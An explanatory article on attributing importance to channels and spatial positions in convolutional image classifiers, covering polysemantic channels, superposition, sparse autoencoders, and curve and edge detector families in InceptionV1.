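# Attributing feature importance to channels and spatial positions in convolutional networks

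## Channels, positions and what it means for a feature to matter

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly on images. It turns the pixels of a picture into an answer, such as the label "Labrador retriever", through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These computations use weights, which are numbers learned from examples during training. Researchers have found that many of the intermediate numbers in trained networks track recognisable properties of the picture, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur or a floppy ear. A property that the network represents in this way is called a feature. Attribution is the attempt to divide the credit for an output among features or the places where they occur. It requires a clear account of what the numbers in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output)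 represent, and of what it means for one of them to be important.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives a one-dimensional example with input 1, 6, 5, 4, 1 and filter −1, 0, 1. Each output is the right value in a group of three minus the left value: 5 − 1 = 4, then 4 − 6 = −2, then 1 − 5 = −4. This filter detects edges, because the sign of the output shows whether the input rises or falls from left to right and the size shows by how much.

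On images the filter is a small block, often three positions high and three wide, and it spans every channel of its input. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue); a hidden layer can have hundreds. Because the layer applies the same weights everywhere, a filter that detects a vertical edge in the top left corner detects one in the bottom right too. A simple non-linear step usually follows, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. For filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the result is

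$$A_{c,i,j} = \max(0,\; w_c \cdot x_{i,j} + b_c)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch of input around that position, $w_c$ holds the filter's weights, the dot means "multiply and add up", and $b_c$ is a learned constant. In Fong's example the ReLU turns 4, −2, −4 into 4, 0, 0. The rise survives and the two falls disappear, so a layer that is to register both needs a second filter with the signs reversed.

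Pooling shrinks the grid between some of the layers. Within each channel, max pooling keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and average pooling takes the mean. Each position in the smaller grid then corresponds to a larger area of the photograph.

At the end of many classifiers comes a more drastic step, global average pooling, which replaces each channel's whole map by its mean. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed it with one map for each class and nothing but the conversion to probabilities afterwards. Later designs put a linear classifier behind it, which computes a score for every class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the channel means. With $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the logit of class $k$ is

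$$y_k = b_k + \sum_c v_{k,c}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{c,i,j}$$

where $v_{k,c}$ is the weight that connects channel $c$ to class $k$. As Lin and colleagues put it, the averaging "sums out the spatial information". One could shuffle the positions of the last grid at random and no logit would change. Spatial arrangement still matters to the answer, but only through the earlier layers, where filters respond to one thing above or beside another.

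Much of the evidence about channels and positions comes from two image classifiers, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. Both were trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, was introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). It has nine modules, each of which applies filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks the resulting channels together. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version of the design introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its shortcut connections add the input of each small group of layers to that group's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

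Researchers who examine channels one at a time favour InceptionV1, partly because it has few enough distinct detectors for a group of people to go through, around 10,000 by an estimate in the online machine learning journal Distill. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its detectors seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why. Results from InceptionV1 may therefore overstate how readable the channels of other networks are.

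### The activation tensor and its slices

For one image, a convolutional layer outputs an activation tensor, a block of numbers with $C$ channels, $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or 100,352 numbers. One of InceptionV1's middle modules outputs 528 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, or 103,488 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the block as a cube and describes three simple ways to cut it.

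The smallest parts are units, each a single number giving the response of one detector at one place. Listing every unit's contribution discards nothing. The list records, for example, that the floppy-ear detector mattered at the upper left of the dog's head. But nobody can read a list of 100,000 entries, and many of the entries are not independent, because one ear in a photograph can raise several neighbouring units of the same channel and units of related channels.

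Dividing the activations of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer by channel gives 2,048 maps, each showing one detector's responses across the grid. (Many authors call a channel a filter or a neuron, though "neuron" sometimes means a single unit.) Each map still contains the locations, but to say how much a channel as a whole contributed to a class, an analyst has to reduce its map to one number by summing or averaging over positions. That number is still tied to a particular detector, but it no longer shows where the detector responded, or whether the total came from one strong response or ten weak ones. Positive contributions at some positions can also cancel negative ones at others, so a channel with large effects in two places can appear to have none.

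The remaining option is to divide the block by position. Each position has an activation vector, the list of all $C$ numbers there, and the 7-by-7 grid has only 49 of these vectors. Taking a total across channels at each position gives a heat map that can be laid over the photograph. The map shows location but not which channels were responsible. A bright cell over a dog's head may come from the ear, the fur, the snout or all of them together, and the same kind of cancellation can occur between channels.

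An analyst can also divide the block into groups that each span several channels and positions. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues did this with matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. It collected channels and positions that were active together into a handful of groups, each with a rough meaning and location. Each image needs its own set of groups.

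### Why a channel is not always one feature

Attributing importance to a channel is informative only if the channel represents something definite. Often it does, but some channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe an InceptionV1 channel that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the three share some subtle quality, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it strongly excites the channel. The resulting images showed whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common property.

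Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each channel of the preceding layer contributed to channel 1660, once for photographs of clocks and once for photographs of cauliflowers. The two profiles should be similar if the channel detected a single shared pattern, but their cosine similarity was only 0.47, where 1 means identical proportions. Hesse and colleagues then split the incoming connections between two new channels and added a third to correct for double counting, so that the network's output stayed the same. They repeated this for every channel in the layer that met their criterion. On average, the new channels responded to their own concept at 114% and 125% of the original channel's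 strength, and to the other concept at −9% and −21%. This shows that the two concepts came largely through different connections. However, the method finds only pairs of concepts that belong to different classes, and its cut-offs were set by hand, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how common polysemantic channels are.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels by using combinations of channels. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1. One layer has a channel for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture, so no channel has to be reserved for cars.

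One can think of a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, meaning a combination of channels in fixed proportions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network would learn to use these extra directions. They generated artificial features of unequal importance, passed them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and trained the network to recover the originals. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when every feature was always present. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more than five, in directions that overlapped. The overlap means that one active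 feature makes others look slightly active, but rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU can remove small errors. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemanticity. Hesse and colleagues note that a network may place its features along directions that do not line up with single channels, even when it has enough channels. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which features come to share a channel although there are enough for each to have its own.

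A channel's total can mix credit for two features, and a feature in superposition can have its credit scattered over channels that seem to represent something else. One response is to attribute importance to directions instead of channels. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve directions and a leftover direction that responded to both. The leftover direction weakened when Gorton increased the pressure to use few directions at a time, which suggests that it was an artefact of the method.

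### Four meanings of importance

The "importance" of a channel can refer to four different quantities, even when the channel has one clear meaning. Suppose a photograph shows a Labrador lying on a lawn with one ear towards the camera, and a middle layer of the network has separate channels for grass, floppy ears and pointed ears.

The activation measures how strongly a feature is present. The grass channel may well have the largest values in the layer, spread over half the grid, while the floppy-ear channel is active at two or three positions. These values are the same whether we are explaining the logit for "Labrador retriever" or the logit for "tennis ball".

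The gradient does refer to a class, because it is the rate at which a class's logit would change if one activation rose slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same. The pointed-ear channel is inactive in this photograph, yet its gradient for "Labrador retriever" could be strongly negative, because a hint of a pointed ear would favour a different breed. A gradient therefore describes how the network's output would change if the picture were slightly different, and a feature that is absent can have a large gradient.

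A feature's contribution is the share of the present logit that it accounts for, measured from a baseline such as zero activation. The common estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient. The floppy ear then receives substantial credit for "Labrador retriever", while the pointed ear receives none because its activation is zero. The grass has a large activation but receives almost no credit if the Labrador logit hardly depends on it, though the same activations might receive a good deal for "tennis ball". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* distinguishes activation, gradient and contribution as bases for grouping units. Grouping by activation shows what the network detected, grouping by gradient shows what would change its behaviour, and grouping by contribution shows what produced the behaviour at hand. It also warned that no method of computing contributions was clearly right.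 When an output depends on several features jointly, there may be no unique way to divide it among them.

Ablation tests a feature's importance experimentally by removing the feature, running the remaining layers again and comparing the logits. Fong applied this to the photograph, searching for the regions whose removal most affected the prediction. Inside the network, one could set a floppy-ear channel to zero. The Labrador logit might barely change, because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to slightly different ear lengths and degrees of droopiness, and the others may be enough for the later layers. Removing all of them at once could then lower the Labrador logit by far more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

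In the last convolutional layer, a channel's contribution always equals the effect of ablating it. The logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so setting a channel to zero removes exactly the contribution it had relative to zero. In earlier layers, each ReLU or max-pooling step before the output can make the two differ. The effect of ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero is an ordinary value for a floppy-ear channel, which is inactive in most photographs, but setting a channel that is active in nearly all of them to zero gives the later layers an input that was rare in training.

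## How features are divided among channels

Positions record where something is in a picture, so a layer's channels represent everything else about it, such as its shape, angle, size and colour. How a network distributes these properties over its channels determines what a single channel's importance can mean. The best-documented case is the first five layers of InceptionV1. In 2020, members of the Circuits project, a research collaboration that published in Distill, examined all 1,056 channels in these layers and sorted them into named groups.

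### A catalogue of the first five layers

The researchers studied each channel by hand, using feature visualisations, photographs that activated it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after.

Most channels in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a few stripes at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue next to its opposite. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. As with Fong's one-dimensional edge filter, the negative copy preserves the negative responses that the ReLU would otherwise discard.

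The second layer combines first-layer channels at each position separately. The catalogue lists edge detectors in this layer that respond to an edge at roughly one angle, even if it shifts slightly within their receptive field (the part of the image that can affect them), and whichever side of it is darker. This tolerance comes from adding up several Gabor filters of similar angle, including the reversed copies.

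The third layer's filters span three by three positions, so they can combine edges into simple shapes. About a quarter of the channels detect lines, responding more to one long line than to a patch of stripes. Others detect tiny curves, corners, diverging lines and textures, and a single channel detects very small circles. All of these shape detectors respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape.

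In the fourth layer, mixed3a, the researchers found well-formed curve detectors and detectors for small circles, triangles and the absence of colour. The colour-absence detectors have large weights that are almost all negative, so any colour suppresses them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a less expected group of fifteen channels in mixed3a, which respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth pattern on the other. This combination often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background.

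The fifth layer, mixed3b, has detectors for object boundaries that combine several cues, including the high-low frequency detectors, colour changes, and edges. It also has larger curve detectors and detectors for spirals, S-shapes, fur that parts in a particular direction, and crude heads. This layer was the hardest to classify. Many of its channels seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal body part, but they respond to so much else that the researchers could not describe them simply.

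The catalogue covers every channel in the five layers, so nobody selected the channels for being easy to interpret. The categories are much less systematic. The researchers suspected that some groups were real and thought others were merely convenient, and they studied a few channels for months and others for minutes. A figure such as "a quarter of the third layer" therefore depends on their judgement of what counts as a line detector. Automatic labels can also be imprecise. One channel in mixed3b correlated best with the label "cat", but on inspection it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

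### Families of transformed copies

Many of the groups are feature families, in which one detector is repeated with variations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several kinds in InceptionV1. Rotated copies of edge, line and curve detectors are common in the early layers. Rescaled copies usually sit in different layers, with detectors for small circles in earlier layers and large circles in later ones. Recoloured copies include detectors for one hue surrounded by its opposite, which persist until the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more so.

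Some variations interact. Either rotating a colour-contrast detector for green on the left and purple on the right by 180 degrees or swapping its two hues gives the channel that detects purple on the left and green on the right. Other families vary in ways that only loosely resemble geometric changes, such as dog-head detectors for long and short snouts.

The technical term for this arrangement is equivariance: transforming the image changes the activations in a matching way. The standard example is the set of ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Let $x$ be the part of an image around one position, and let $f(x)$ be the list of responses that the ten detectors give there. Let $g$ stand for a rotation by one step, which would be 36 degrees if the detectors were evenly spaced. The family is equivariant if

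$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

On the left-hand side, $g$ rotates the picture, and on the right-hand side it moves each of the ten responses one place along the list. A curve that excites the third detector should excite the fourth after one step and the third again after ten. The response of a circle detector, by contrast, is invariant under rotation, so $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a family of line detectors needs to cover only 180 degrees, and some cross-hatched textures repeat after 90.

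The real curve detectors satisfy the equation only approximately, because they are unevenly spaced and leave some orientations poorly covered. *Zoom In* describes testing whether they are rotated copies by gradually rotating photographs that strongly excite one detector and recording the whole family's responses. As the first detector's response fades, its neighbour's grows, and together the detectors respond around the full circle. This rules out the possibility that each channel responds to a different object that happens to contain a curve, such as a clock for one and a cup for another. If that were so, there would be no reason to expect a rotated clock to excite the neighbouring channel.

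The Circuits researchers repeated the test with drawn curves, whose angle, radius and colour they could vary separately. The strongest responses were up to 24 standard deviations above a channel's average. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved a response by several standard deviations. One researcher also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they showed a suitable curve. The labels matched one detector's activation levels well.

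No other family has been tested as thoroughly. Olah and colleagues describe most of their examples of equivariance as curated, and they chose some of the channels for their clean weights and even spacing. They also note that a family can have missing members, or a member whose connections differ slightly from the rest. They report finding some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images, but they don't say what share of channels belong to a family.

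#### Why rotated copies need their own channels

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it needs only one channel to detect a given feature wherever it appears. Without this constraint, the first layer of a network learns separate copies of the same Gabor filter at different positions.

Rotation has no such provision. Consider two small filters for a greyscale image:

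$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left filter responds where brightness rises from left to right. The right filter is the left one turned by 90 degrees, and it responds where brightness rises from top to bottom. Sliding the left filter across the image never produces the right one. To detect both patterns, a network must learn two separate sets of weights, each of which produces its own channel. The same is true of filters that differ in size or colour, or that are mirror images of each other.

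The channel and position indices of the activation tensor have different roles. Moving a curve sideways in a photograph shifts the response to another position in the same channel, while rotating the photograph shifts it to both another position and another channel. The credit for "a curve" can therefore be split among ten channels, even when each is easy to interpret, and a ranking of individual channels may place all ten below a channel that is the only one detecting its feature.

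Engineers can also build rotation in by forcing the weights of rotated copies to match. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half of the channels came in sets of 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tried to tune it, but it still developed counterparts of several families from mixed3b, including the detectors for curves, boundaries and parting fur. This supports the catalogue, because the families appeared where the researchers had predicted them. However, the result comes from one network, and the match between the two sets of features is visual.

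### Features that gather in one branch

The order of the channels in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so any feature is as likely to be channel 5 as channel 205. But from the fourth layer of InceptionV1 onwards, the parallel filters of each module form four branches that exchange no information. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that features of one kind tend to gather in one branch.

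The clearest cases are the branches with 5×5 filters. In mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the 256 channels but contains all nine of the detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 channels and contains all 30 curve-related detectors, a category that includes circles, spirals and S-shapes. If channels were assigned to branches at random, the probability would be less than one in $10^8$ for the first result and less than one in $10^{20}$ for the second. These counts cover whole layers, so they are more systematic than a set of chosen examples, but they still rely on hand-made categories.

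Voss and colleagues hypothesise that branches specialise because of a feedback loop during training. Training favours features in the early part of a branch that the later part can use, and the later part builds its features from those the early part supplies. The researchers argue that filter size alone does not explain the specialisation, although a large filter may suit curves better. Mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers that work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, so if only size mattered, curves should gather in the 5×5 branch of both layers. In mixed3a, however, that branch specialises in colour.

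Results from the first layers of other networks suggest that branches make an existing division more visible. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had its first two layers split into two branches so that it could be trained on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed mostly in one branch and colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other designs, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two, unbranched layers of an InceptionV1 model using singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour channels from black-and-white ones, meaning that the two groups tend to connect to different channels in the next layer.

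The evidence is weaker for later layers. Voss and colleagues saw only small clusters in AlexNet's later layers, and these were hard to tell from noise. They had not fully catalogued mixed4a, the sixth layer of InceptionV1, and could only suggest that its 5×5 branch specialised in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry.

### Features that single channels do not show

All of these counts treat each channel as one feature, but the curve family shows the limits of that assumption. Its ten detectors leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. The layer also has "double curve" channels, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps. Information about curves at those angles may therefore be present in combinations of channels, and an analyst who examined the channels one at a time might miss it.

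Sparse autoencoders can find such combinations. For the activation vector $x$ at one position, an autoencoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each direction $d_i$ in its dictionary. From these strengths it builds an approximation of the vector:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $b$ all come from training, which minimises

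$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures how far the approximation is from the original vector. The second penalises each direction used, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has channels, so many different sums could reproduce the same vector, and the penalty favours those with few terms.

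Suppose that two channels both have the value 3 at some position and all the others are zero. If each dictionary direction corresponded to one channel, the penalty would be $(3 + 3)\lambda = 6\lambda$. A single direction with weight 1 on each of the two channels has length $\sqrt{2}$ and reproduces the same values at strength 3, for a penalty of $3\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 4.2\lambda$. If the two channels often rise together in this proportion, training therefore tends to give the combination its own direction, without using human categories such as curves or angles.

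For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, taking ten positions from each and favouring those with large activations. Each autoencoder processed five billion vectors. For the curve detectors, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, with eight dictionary directions per channel.

Gorton then showed the network drawn curves of many angles and radii. Some directions closely matched the known curve channels. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no channel had a clear response. The layer therefore represents more orientations than its individual channels clearly respond to. The split of channel 359 in mixed3b, a double curve channel, is consistent with this, since two of its three main components were ordinary curve detectors for different orientations.

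The autoencoder also split channels outside the curve family. Channel 44 in the second layer, which could not be classified in the catalogue, was divided among directions for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast, and position-tolerant edges. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded most to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton presents these results as examples and expects the pattern to be general, but does not defend that claim systematically. The curve measurements cover a controlled range of stimuli, but the paper does not count how many of the layer's channels would split this way.

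Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches because each feature seemed likely to stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. A later autoencoder, trained on all of mixed3b, showed that many features spread over several branches. The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none. Curve detectors were prominent among the features concentrated in that branch, consistent with the earlier count. But no feature lay wholly inside it, so an attribution restricted to the 5×5 channels would miss part of the credit for curves.

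*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the search to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where channels are harder to interpret. Instead of using the sparsity penalty in the formula above, k-sparse autoencoders keep the 32 strongest directions for each vector and set the others to zero. In mixed4b and mixed4c, features for animals in a particular pose or part of the picture drew heavily on the 5×5 branch. In mixed4d and mixed4e, the emphasis shifted to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d drew largely on a branch with 1×1 filters. The mixed4a examples were consistent with the earlier suggestion about complex shapes.

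Specialisation is looser in mixed4d than in mixed3b. Most features for animal parts in mixed4d had between 40% and 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, which is a large share for a small branch but leaves about half of the weight elsewhere. Bozoukov plotted the branch shares of all the learned features, but identified what they detect only for selected examples and did not fully catalogue any branch. The claim that the same kinds of feature recur in the same branch from layer to layer depends mostly on a few traced connections and on two-dimensional maps that look similar.

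### Matching the copies automatically

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions but doesn't identify which are rotated copies of each other. Researchers found the families in the catalogue by inspection. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds this matching into the training.

The method starts with 32 versions of each photograph, which are 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and a mirrored version of each. The group crosscoder has to reconstruct the activation vectors at corresponding positions in all 32 versions from the vector at one position in the original photograph alone. Each entry in its dictionary therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. In an entry for a curve detector, the first block describes the combination of channels that responds to the upright curve, the second describes the combination that responds after a turn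 of 22.5 degrees, and so on through the rotations.

Two curve detectors that are 45 degrees apart should have the same blocks in the same order, but with different starting points. Shifting one entry by two blocks makes it match the other. To compare features $i$ and $j$, Gorton tries every such shift and reflection $g$ and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\; \cos\big(d_i,\; g(d_j)\big)$$

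Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two dictionary entries, and cos is their cosine similarity. A reflection swaps the rotated and mirrored halves of an entry. It then keeps the first block of the new mirrored half in place and reverses the order of the rest, so that the rotated blocks still run anticlockwise and the mirrored ones clockwise.

Gorton applied this to mixed3b and used the similarities to draw a map of all the learned features. The features formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to families in the hand-made catalogue. One cluster ran continuously from rounded dents to sharp corners. A map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder showed some order within families but blurred the boundaries between them. The blocks within one entry also show a feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn.

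The procedure compares every learned feature with every other by a fixed rule, but the interpretation of the results is less systematic. Gorton labelled the clusters by inspection, reported no score for their agreement with the catalogue, and showed the symmetry analysis for three features. The clusters are still useful evidence, because training used no information about the catalogue's categories.

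A group crosscoder becomes larger with every transformation it includes, since each needs its own block. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a more compact approach. They asked whether a single matrix $M$ could describe what a quarter-turn of the image does to a layer's activations. Shifting the responses of ten curve detectors by one place is a simple case of such a matrix, but $M$ may also mix channels in any proportion. If $\psi(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$ and $g$ rotates the image by 90 degrees, the hope is that

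$$\psi(g^p x) \approx M^p\,\psi(x)$$

for any number $p$ of quarter-turns. In two small networks that compressed and reconstructed drawings of simple shapes, the fitted matrix explained over 98% of the variance. The assumption that rotation changes nothing explained 49% in one network and only 5% in the other, a convolutional one.

Erdogan and Lucic then trained a sparse autoencoder to give the same reconstruction however the image was rotated, and used $M$ to restore the rotation afterwards. This avoids needing a separate dictionary direction for each orientation. They tested it on 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain shape appeared in a certain quarter of the image at a certain angle. When reconstructions were limited to a small number of dictionary directions, simple classifiers were generally more accurate with those from the new autoencoder than with those from ordinary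 sparse autoencoders. When the classifiers used the direction strengths instead, performance fell on questions about position and angle, as expected, since the code discards rotation. The new autoencoder also reconstructed less accurately than ordinary ones for the same number of directions in use.

The 180 questions cover every combination of shape, place and angle in the drawings, so this evaluation is systematic within its artificial setting. Its relevance to photograph classifiers is uncertain. The layer studied in the convolutional network had 256 channels at a single position, so it had no grid over which a feature could move.

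### One curve feature or many

Sparse autoencoders added more curve detectors, at orientations between those of the curve channels. But orientation is continuous, so there is no obvious number of detectors at which to stop. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the channels and the autoencoder's directions are both fragments of one larger feature.

Fel and colleagues use blocks of several directions as dictionary entries. Only a few blocks can be active at a time, but the directions within an active block can combine in any way, so one block can represent both the presence of a curve and its angle. In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions responded to drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's contribution to the activation vector traced a closed loop. They broke this loop down into components that repeat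 once, twice, three times or more during the turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The component that repeats once differs between a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees, while the component that repeats twice is the same for both.

The curve result concerns one well-known family, chosen because the answer was already partly known. Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Because the data had the structure that the method assumes, the test shows that blocks can recover such features where they exist, but not how many features of real networks have that form.

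The ten curve channels remain distinct parts of the network, each with its own weights and ReLU, and an experimenter can remove one and leave the other nine. The directions in a dictionary depend more on the analyst's choices. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which deals mainly with language models, that separate training runs can divide the same continuous feature at different places. The importance assigned to "the curve at 30 degrees" may then change between dictionaries, even if the total for all curves stays much the same.

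## How a network combines repeated detectors such as edge detectors

Each layer computes its channels from those of the layer before. When the earlier layer contains a feature family, the later layer often has to merge the family's copies of a detector. For example, a network may need to recognize a dog's outline whether the dog is darker or lighter than the lawn, and a dog's head whichever way it faces. In InceptionV1, researchers have traced how the weights merge copies that are opposite, mirrored or rotated. Pooling merges the responses of one detector at different positions.

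### Opposite copies of an edge filter

Let $f$ be the response of an edge filter before the ReLU. The filter with all its weights reversed has the response $-f$ at the same place. Adding the two channels after their ReLUs gives

$$\max(0,f)+\max(0,-f)=|f|$$

because one of the two terms is always zero and the other equals the size of $f$. Fong's one-dimensional edge filter, which gave 4, −2 and −4 on its short input, shows the effect:

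| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response $f$ | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| Channel for $f$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel for $-f$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of the channels | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The sum registers all three edges and discards the information about which side is darker.

Networks learn the opposite copies on their own. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched every filter in AlexNet with the filter in the same layer that was most nearly its negative. In the first layer, the matches were much closer to exact opposites than matches among random filters were, but the difference shrank in deeper layers. They suspected that the ReLU was the cause, and tested this by replacing it with a step that outputs both $\max(0,f)$ and $\max(0,-f)$ for each filter. The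 opposite pairs then disappeared. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network with this step and half as many filters had an error rate of 33.7%, compared with 36.3% for the original.

They also tried a network that computed $|f|$ at every layer, which merges the two signs of every filter's output. Its error rate was 35.0%, lower than the original network's but higher than that of the network that kept both signs. The sign of an edge is evidently useful for some purposes, and learned weights can merge some pairs while keeping others separate.

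InceptionV1 performs the merger in the edge detectors of its second layer, which the Circuits researchers call complex Gabors.

A short calculation shows why adding several Gabor filters and their negatives makes these detectors tolerant of small shifts. Take an idealised Gabor filter and slide a pattern of stripes sideways beneath it. The response rises and falls as $\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the shift measured as an angle and 360 degrees is the distance from one dark stripe to the next. Adding the negative copy gives $|\cos\varphi|$, which still drops to zero at 90 degrees. A second Gabor filter displaced by a quarter of a cycle has the response $\sin\varphi$. The two filters and their negatives together give

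$$|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|$$

which always lies between 1 and 1.41. The combined response therefore never falls by more than about 30%, however far the stripes move. InceptionV1's actual first-layer filters are less regular than this, so its complex Gabors achieve the effect only roughly.

### Mirrored copies and the union over cases

The same pattern appears much later in the network with dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways in InceptionV1, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways run in parallel over three layers, and channels in each have negative weights to their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between them. A later channel has positive weights from both and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues use the term "unioning over cases" for detecting the alternatives separately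 and then combining them.

The network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways and combines them only at the end, so each pathway can test whether the eyes, fur and snout are arranged correctly. A single channel that responded to any jumble of these features would be a cruder detector. In one intermediate step, a channel for a head with a neck has positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final channel, which responds to heads facing either way, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

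The pathways inhibit each other, so evidence for both directions at once can produce a weaker response than clear evidence for one. The union therefore behaves partly like "one or the other, but not both". Olah and colleagues also note that some parts of a head influence the final detectors without passing through either pathway, so the two pathways do not account for the whole response.

### Rotated copies around a ring

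Curve detectors for different orientations can be combined into a circle detector by giving each one positive weights at the place where its piece of the circle would be. The detector for a curve that bulges upwards has its positive weights above the centre, the one for a curve that bulges to the right has them to the right, and so on around the ring. Let $C_\theta(p)$ be the activation at position $p$ of the curve detector for orientation $\theta$. The circle detector's activation is

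$$\text{circle}(p)=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_\theta\sum_r W_\theta(r)\,C_\theta(p+r)\Big)$$

where $r$ is an offset from the centre, $W_\theta(r)$ is the weight from that detector at that offset, and $b$ is a constant. The weights rotate with the detectors:

$$W_{\theta+\delta}(R_\delta r)=W_\theta(r)$$

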